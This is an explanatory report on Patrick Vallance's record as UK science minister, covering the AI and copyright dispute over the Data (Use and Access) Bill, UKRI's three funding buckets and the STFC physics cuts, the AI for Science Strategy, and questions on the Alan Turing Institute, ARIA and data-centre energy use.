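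Near the end of his speech, Vallance reminded peers that he had called for "early clarity on this matter" in his 2023 review. He did not mention that he had also said what the answer should be, which was the outcome most of the speakers feared. He may have changed his mind since then, or he may have been keeping to the government's line.

Two days later he answered a debate on how rights reservation would work in practice. He said the system would have to be "simple, effective and accessible" for rights holders of all sizes, and that the government would not go ahead unless it was confident of this (Hansard, *Creative Industries*, 2025). Asked whether suitable tools existed, he said some did but were "not good enough yet", though they were improving very fast. He drew on his time as chair of the Natural History Museum, which had tried to block outsiders from taking its data. He also admitted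 that the government's assessment of the options contained no detailed figures on their economic effects, because little evidence was available.

### Whether scraping is copying

On 11 February the MP George Freeman asked Vallance how a government that favoured AI could avoid damaging the creative industries. Vallance told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that copyright was in one sense straightforward, because anyone who puts large parts of another person's book into their own has broken it. "The debate is around web-scraping", he said, where a machine may "look at hundreds of thousands of books" to learn how to write one.

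Rights holders reply that a machine cannot look at a book without copying it, and under current law they are right. Kyle's consultation paper had stated two months earlier that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless an exception applies, and the 2026 report states the same about downloading a training set. The government's preferred option also depended on this, because developers would not need an exception if scraping did not involve copying.

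Vallance's distinction makes more sense as an argument about what the law ought to be. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, and leaves readers free to use the facts and ideas. Developers say their models do much the same as those readers. In its response to the consultation, Google described its models as storing "learned relationships" and not the works themselves. The High Court accepted something similar in 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images's case against the British developer Stability AI. It ruled that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but that Stability's model was not, because there was no evidence that it contained Getty's pictures. But some models do memorise works. A court in Munich found that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics, because it could reproduce them.

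The developers also have a serious practical case. Nobody can easily negotiate terms for billions of separate items. Big American companies can train models wherever the law suits them, but most British developers are small firms that adapt existing models and cannot easily move that work abroad. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, argued that others would train on British material whatever the UK decided, and that only the economic benefit would go elsewhere.

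But the firms that can most easily choose where to operate also care about energy prices, computing capacity and investment, so changing copyright law might not bring them to Britain. Licensing is also more feasible than developers sometimes suggest, at least for publishers with a catalogue to sell. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so.

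### What Parliament finally required

Vallance did not lead for the government in the later stages of the bill. After the Commons removed Kidron's amendments, she proposed narrower ones about transparency. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a junior minister at DSIT, dealt with them in the Lords and tabled the government's motions of 15 May, which appear in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

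Peers backed Kidron four more times between 12 May and 4 June, each time by more than 100 votes. One version of her amendment would have made ministers lay draft regulations within six months of publishing a report on AI and copyright. The Commons rejected it on 22 May because it "would involve charges on public funds", a formal ground that let MPs avoid addressing its merits. By June, AI and copyright was the "single remaining issue" between the two Houses, as the government put it in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). On 4 June Kidron told peers that it was not neutral to stop the creative industries from identifying who was taking their work (Hansard, 2025).

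The Lords gave way a week later, and the bill became law on 19 June 2025. The Act required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI, both within nine months. The report had to cover developers' access to works, transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement. Although Kidron had won every vote in the Lords, the Act placed no new duty on AI developers. It also created no copyright exception for them, leaving the government free to decide later.

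### The 2026 report and the law since

The government published both documents on 18 March 2026 and announced that rights reservation was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It had received 11,520 responses to its consultation, and only 3% of respondents favoured that option. Most responses came from the creative side, and many used templates from campaigning organisations, so the figures do not measure public opinion, though they do show how little support the government had found for its compromise.

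Some developers also opposed the proposed copyright exception. They expected that if opting out became easy, so many rights holders would do it that the exception would be of little use. Vallance had promised peers that the government would go ahead only if opting out was simple and effective. Keeping that promise would have reduced the material developers could use without a licence, so better opt-out tools could not have resolved the conflict between rights holders' control and developers' access.

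The UK government did not choose another option, but said it would gather more evidence, work with industry on good practice in transparency, and leave the licensing market alone for now. It also decided not to apply British copyright law to the training of foreign models. It pointed to the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace where museums, archives and other owners could license digitised material. Vallance had spoken in January 2025 of museum collections whose data had great commercial value, but he did not propose the Exchange. A secretary of state, rather than Vallance, announced the change of policy.

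The courts have not settled the matter either. Getty's case against Stability AI reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The appeal concerns the import of a finished model, so the judges will not rule on whether a developer may train one in the UK.

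In August 2026 the government told supporters of Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for a legal duty to disclose training data, that it was looking at best practice as part of a wider review. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported that in October Australia was considering an opt-out exception like the one Britain had just rejected. The same month Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, since the abolition of DSIT had left this unclear. She also asked what Murray's department was doing to ensure that the government's AI strategy, now the responsibility of Vallance's Taskforce, took account of creators.

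## Research funding and AI for science

Vallance had far more influence over research money than over the AI bill or copyright. Since April 2026, UKRI, which he oversaw as minister, has divided its budget under a scheme he described to MPs in February 2025. The new budget included a large increase for AI but left the council that funds particle physics and astronomy short of money. He had to explain the shortfall to Parliament in his last months in office.

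### The three buckets

David Willetts, a former science minister, had said that the holder of the job should try to win the biggest possible budget for science. Vallance disagreed. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 11 February 2025 that a budget was only "an input measure", and that a minister should make sure the country got the most from the money. He divided research funding into three "buckets" and said what he expected from each:

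- **Curiosity-driven research**, in which scientists choose their own questions, would bring no economic return within five years. He asked MPs to accept this and avoid "false promises around economic growth".
- **Research on government and societal priorities**, such as the industrial strategy, should attract at least £3 of private money for every £1 of public money.
- **Support for companies** should produce firms that start in the UK, grow and stay.

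Vallance wanted MPs to see how much funding went to each purpose, which a single total hid, and to ask what the country got back. The MP Steve Race pointed out that 52.8% of UKRI's spending in 2021–22 went to the south-east of England and 1.7% to Wales. Vallance replied that curiosity-driven research will always cluster around certain equipment and groups of people, but the other two kinds of spending should reach much more of the country.

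He gave another reason a year later, in evidence published as the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). He had seen companies decide they could do without basic research for a while, and thought a government might do the same. A separate budget line was meant to protect it. The danger is that a separate line also makes it easy for the Treasury to identify £14.5 billion as a possible cut, since the money will earn nothing before the next election. Vallance's defence was that a country that loses this research takes a very long time to recover it.

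Under the Haldane principle, which takes its name from a 1918 report on government, ministers may set broad priorities for research and move money towards the subjects they prefer, but experts choose between grant applications. Vallance told MPs that ministers should not direct curiosity-driven research towards particular subjects, though they could direct the rest. When Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked in March 2026 whether the government was taking more control over the types of research it funded, Vallance said that it was doing so "very deliberately" through the funding buckets, and that this was appropriate. He then said that the types of research had not changed and that people could simply see more clearly where the money went. The two answers are hard to reconcile. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* supports the first, since it describes "a pivot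 to targeted programmes to deliver on government priorities".

Lord Stern, an economist, worried that the buckets would replace rigid divisions between disciplines with a rigid division between pure and applied work, when the best research moves between the two. Vallance accepted the risk and said UKRI would be able to transfer money between buckets. He gave AI as an example of a subject the old system served badly, because it belonged to no single research council but would "change every single aspect of academic research".

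### Where the £38.6 billion goes

The totals Vallance gave the Lords committee on 3 March 2026 match UKRI's published allocations for the four years from April 2026. UKRI had added a fourth category for costs that the other three share.

| Category | 2026–27 (£m) | 2029–30 (£m) | Four-year total (£m) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | 14,484 | 37.5% |
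| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | 8,320 | 21.6% |
| Support for companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | 7,366 | 19.1% |
| Infrastructure, skills and other shared costs | 2,004 | 2,227 | 8,416 | 21.8% |
| All | 9,220 | 9,986 | 38,586 | 100% |

Curiosity-driven research receives the most money, but its annual budget falls by £15 million before inflation, while the other categories rise by between 11% and 19%. UKRI explains that it will move some items to other categories in 2027. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a lobby group, found it unclear whether that accounts for the whole change or whether the government is also spending less on such research.

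The £14.5 billion labelled as curiosity-driven research includes a block grant of about £8.9 billion to English universities, which they may spend on any kind of research. Vallance said the grant was in that category "because you had to put it somewhere". Only £3.3 billion, or 23% of the total, pays for grants that scientists win with their own proposals.

UKRI has earmarked £1.58 billion for AI, about 4% of the total, with £1.13 billion coming from the money for government priorities and £452 million from support for companies. Annual AI spending across the two categories rises from £244 million in 2026–27 to £524 million in 2029–30. Within government priorities, annual AI spending grows by £254 million but the whole category grows by only £252 million, so total funding for everything else in it falls slightly. UKRI sets no separate sum for AI within curiosity-driven research, though scientists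 can apply for grants there. Vallance told Drayson that some AI funding also comes from the shared costs.

### The dispute over cuts

By March 2026 many scientists believed that the government was cutting basic research. Several research councils had paused grants, and scientists and the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, had written to the Lords committee to warn that cuts threatened the future of basic research. Lord Mair, the chair, asked Vallance whether the government meant to cut curiosity-driven research in favour of the other buckets. Vallance said this was "the exact opposite of the position".

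Vallance explained each pause. The biology council had stopped taking applications for a few weeks while it abolished deadlines. The engineering council was opening one programme to other disciplines. The medical council would start a new round in May, once it could tell applicants about all the money on offer. "They are not cuts; they are pauses", he said. He was probably right about the councils' budgets, but a researcher on a short contract can still lose their job during a gap of a few months. Vallance, a former academic, said he understood why people cared about continuous funding.

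Vallance's main evidence was that funding for investigator-led research would rise from £737 million a year to £866 million by the end of the spending period. UKRI's documents give both figures. The increase is 17.5%, or about 9% after the Treasury's assumed inflation. But £78 million of the £129 million rise comes in the first year, when UKRI also changed its categories. A diagram by UKRI (2026) gives £737 million for "responsive research" under the old system and £815 million for "applicant-led research" under the new one, and UKRI warns against direct comparisons with earlier budgets. Part of the increase also makes up for some smaller university funds that UKRI is closing. The figures were fair evidence that scientists could compete for more grant money, but they did not cover curiosity-driven research as a whole, which Mair had asked about.

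The most serious complaints came from physicists. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), one of UKRI's seven research councils, funds university research in particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics, runs large national laboratories, and pays British subscriptions to international ones such as CERN. Its core annual budget was to rise by only £7 million over four years, to £842 million, according to Physics World's *Future of UK physics threatened by ruinous funding cuts*. Meanwhile, the costs of energy, wages and foreign subscriptions were rising, and the council had taken on more staff and projects. Vallance said that other research councils had covered its overspending in earlier years.

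In January 2026 STFC told researchers in these fields to plan for 70% of their 2024–25 budget, according to a timeline by the Particle Physics Advisory Panel (PPAP, 2026). Projects then had to describe how cuts of 20%, 40% and 60% would affect them. Vallance met representatives of the researchers on 3 February. A month later he told the Lords that there had been "no statement about a 30% reduction", only a request to work out what such reductions would mean. A planning assumption is not a final decision, but university groups had to decide whether to keep staff before they knew the outcome. The Institute of Physics, the professional body for physicists, reported that research groups had identified more than 200 roles at risk.

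Baroness Willis of Summertown asked whether the trouble came from removing a barrier that had protected STFC's research money from the costs of its facilities. Vallance said there had never been a "hard partition". Drayson, science minister after the 2008 financial crash, then recalled that ministers had introduced protections at that time for this purpose.

Vallance conceded to the committee that UKRI's "comms have been terrible". Better letters would have calmed the scientists whose grants were only on hold, but would not have closed the gap in STFC's budget. Vallance called the physicists' concern "very legitimate". He promised that research would not suffer while UKRI worked out how to pay for the facilities, and said his first priority was to protect and grow curiosity-driven research.

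STFC made a concession on 14 April by announcing extra money for junior researchers, Times Higher Education's *Postdoc cuts on hold as under-fire STFC announces extra funding* (2026) reported. CaSE's *An update on UKRI’s funding changes* reports that Vallance and Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, also admitted that a delay in issuing grants had been a mistake.

In July, shortly before Vallance resigned, UKRI announced its final decision to cut spending on particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics by 2.7% over four years, far less than researchers had feared. It promised to keep the number of junior researchers on grants at the 2025–26 level and to pay all international subscriptions. Most of the cuts fall on facilities and laboratories. The budget for three big facilities will fall by 15%, and STFC's spending on its national laboratories, excluding buildings, will fall by 58%. UKRI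 is providing £135 million from elsewhere in its budget to soften the change. If STFC misses its targets for savings and income in 2027 and 2028, it may have to close one of the big facilities.

Vallance had therefore protected university physics from the worst cuts, but he had not increased its funding. If the 2.7% is a cash figure, as such figures usually are, inflation makes the real reduction about 10%. Reactions in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UKRI announcing outcome of STFC budget* were divided. The president of the Royal Astronomical Society was relieved that the severe cuts had not happened, while the president of the Institute of Physics warned of lasting damage. James Naismith, a structural biologist, said that the loudest campaigners had asked for university research and subscriptions to be spared, and that colleagues in the national laboratories were bearing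 the consequences.

The dispute outlasted Vallance's time as minister. Later in July STFC published a list of projects that it would stop funding when their current grants end. They include e-MERLIN, a network of radio telescopes run from Jodrell Bank, and a planned upgrade to LHCb, an experiment at CERN. The UK will still pay its full CERN subscription, but not its share of the upgrade. Two Nobel laureates joined scientists in condemning the withdrawal, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal* (2026). On 23 November, Salmon's *Trade union has "lost confidence" in UKRI chief executive* (2026) reported that the Prospect union, which represents STFC staff, had written to Chapman about the cuts and a voluntary redundancy scheme. Its general secretary complained that UKRI was making the cuts without seriously assessing their economic effects.

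### The AI for Science Strategy

Vallance and Narayan signed the foreword to the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, published on 20 November 2025. They wrote that AI could greatly increase what scientists achieve, and that British institutions might fall behind if they adopted it too slowly. The strategy has 15 actions, most of which concern data, computing power, or people and research culture. It concentrates on five fields: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies.

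The case for spending on data rests on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had deposited more than 170,000 structures over five decades in a standard format. Few other fields have a comparable dataset. The government therefore plans to pay for new datasets and to have UKRI's laboratories store all useful experimental data in reusable form by 2030. It will also test ways to collect the results of failed experiments. Scientists rarely publish these, and a model trained only on successes may overestimate the chance that an experiment will work.

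Over five years, the government aims to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers who can combine AI with another science. It also wants better careers for the software engineers and data specialists this research depends on.

The first "mission" is to be able, by 2030, to develop drugs ready for trials within 100 days. This covers the work before a drug reaches human volunteers: finding a biological target, designing a molecule that binds to it, and predicting whether the molecule will be toxic. Clinical trials come afterwards and can take years. The government has put £8 million into OpenBind, a group of researchers who are measuring how thousands of potential drugs attach to proteins, so that others can train AI models on the results.

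OpenBind works at Diamond Light Source, an Oxfordshire machine that produces intense X-rays. UKRI is cutting the combined budget of Diamond and two other facilities by 15%. The strategy included a promise to improve Diamond's capacity to produce data for AI. Rathbone (2026) warned in *Significant cuts following STFC prioritisation* that the cuts could undermine the government's own plans for AI and quantum technology. STFC is also reducing its spending on computing by £10 million a year. Ministers may still pay for the improvements to Diamond separately, but new equipment is less useful if there are fewer staff to help visiting scientists use it.

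The strategy has up to £137 million, about 7% of the £2 billion the government has set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan between 2026 and 2030. Vallance told peers in June 2025 that the government had accepted all 50 of the plan's recommendations.

UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026. Its six priorities are developing the technology, using AI in research, skills, innovation, trustworthy AI, and data and infrastructure. Charlotte Deane, who heads the engineering council, leads a single AI programme across UKRI. The strategy's £1.6 billion had already been allocated to AI in the December budget. UKRI will also deliver the £137 million for AI in science, some of which may already be included in the £1.6 billion.

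### Public computing and what the government has delivered

Training a scientific AI model can require thousands of specialised chips, which few universities can afford. In February 2025 Vallance told MPs that the state had to pay for machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, because the private sector would not. His argument holds only for machines open to university researchers, since technology companies build far larger AI computers for themselves. The two computers cost £300 million and form the core of the AI Research Resource, which gives scientists free computing time. The government has committed £1 billion to expanding the resource. UKRI is separately spending £750 million on a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh.

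Researchers can apply for up to 10,000 chip-hours of computing time for a small project, or up to a million for a large one. The government will let one team use about 80% of the system for two weeks for its missions. A Cambridge group has already used public computing time to develop MACE, an AI model that predicts how materials behave.

Another part of the AI budget goes to companies. The Sovereign AI Unit, chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise, has almost £500 million to build up British AI firms. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, Narayan (2025) also promised that the government would buy up to £100 million of British AI chips once they reached a required performance. Vallance made a general case for such purchases in the Lords in March 2026, saying that an early government contract can do more for a young company than a grant because it attracts private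 investors.

By late 2026 the clearest results were in computing, and several predate the strategy. Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, and OpenBind received its first money that June. Since then the government has opened applications for computing time, and in January 2026 it announced a £36 million upgrade to Dawn. In March a peer asked what ministers were doing to help researchers use AI. Vallance's written answer of 1 April, published by Hansard, listed the 15 actions as support the strategy would provide and gave no results. The main targets, for stored data and faster drug discovery, are not due until 2030.

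### The Alan Turing Institute, ARIA and data centres

Vallance also answered questions in the Lords about research bodies he did not run. In May 2025 Lord Clement-Jones said that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, was closing at least 21 projects, that three of its four science directors had resigned, and that staff had written of a "catastrophic decline in trust" in its leaders. Vallance replied that the institute was independent and was handling the changes itself (Hansard). He said a 2023 review had found it was spread too thinly, and that it would now concentrate on health, the environment, defence and security, and fundamental AI. His reply explained the project closures but did not explain why staff had lost confidence in the institute's leaders.

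He was more personally committed to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious projects that may well fail, and had sat on its board before becoming a minister. In opposition, Labour had voted to bring ARIA under the Freedom of Information Act, and in July 2025 Clement-Jones asked whether the government would now do so. Vallance said it had no such plans. He argued that ARIA was a small body that already published details of its grants, and that it had spent 300 hours in a few months on requests under separate environmental rules. He also said other countries had failed to copy the American agency on which ARIA is based because they kept their versions on "too short a leash".

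Clement-Jones pointed out that DARPA, the best-known of the American agencies, is subject to freedom of information law. Vallance answered that DARPA is much larger. CaSE reports that ARIA's annual budget is to rise from £184 million to £400 million by 2029–30, which will narrow the gap. Since at least May 2023, before he became a minister, Vallance had thought that ministers should leave ARIA alone, so he was not merely defending a government line.

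On the same day, peers questioned him about the electricity and water that data centres use. He said data centres accounted for about 2.5% of the country's energy, though that figure fits their share of electricity alone. He also said their use would grow from 7 to 62 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, about a tenth of the expected total, and hoped that more efficient chips and small nuclear reactors would help. Companies that wanted to build in an AI growth zone, an area the government has chosen for large data centres, had to show how much water they would need and agree a plan with the local supplier.

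The Bishop of Oxford had complained that nobody kept a formal record of existing data centres or the water they used. The conditions for growth zones do not address this, because they apply only to new proposals. Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, asked whether the government could do more to make technology companies disclose what AI consumes. Vallance cited research suggesting that AI might save slightly more energy across industry than it uses, and said a working group was studying the problem, but he did not promise to require disclosure.
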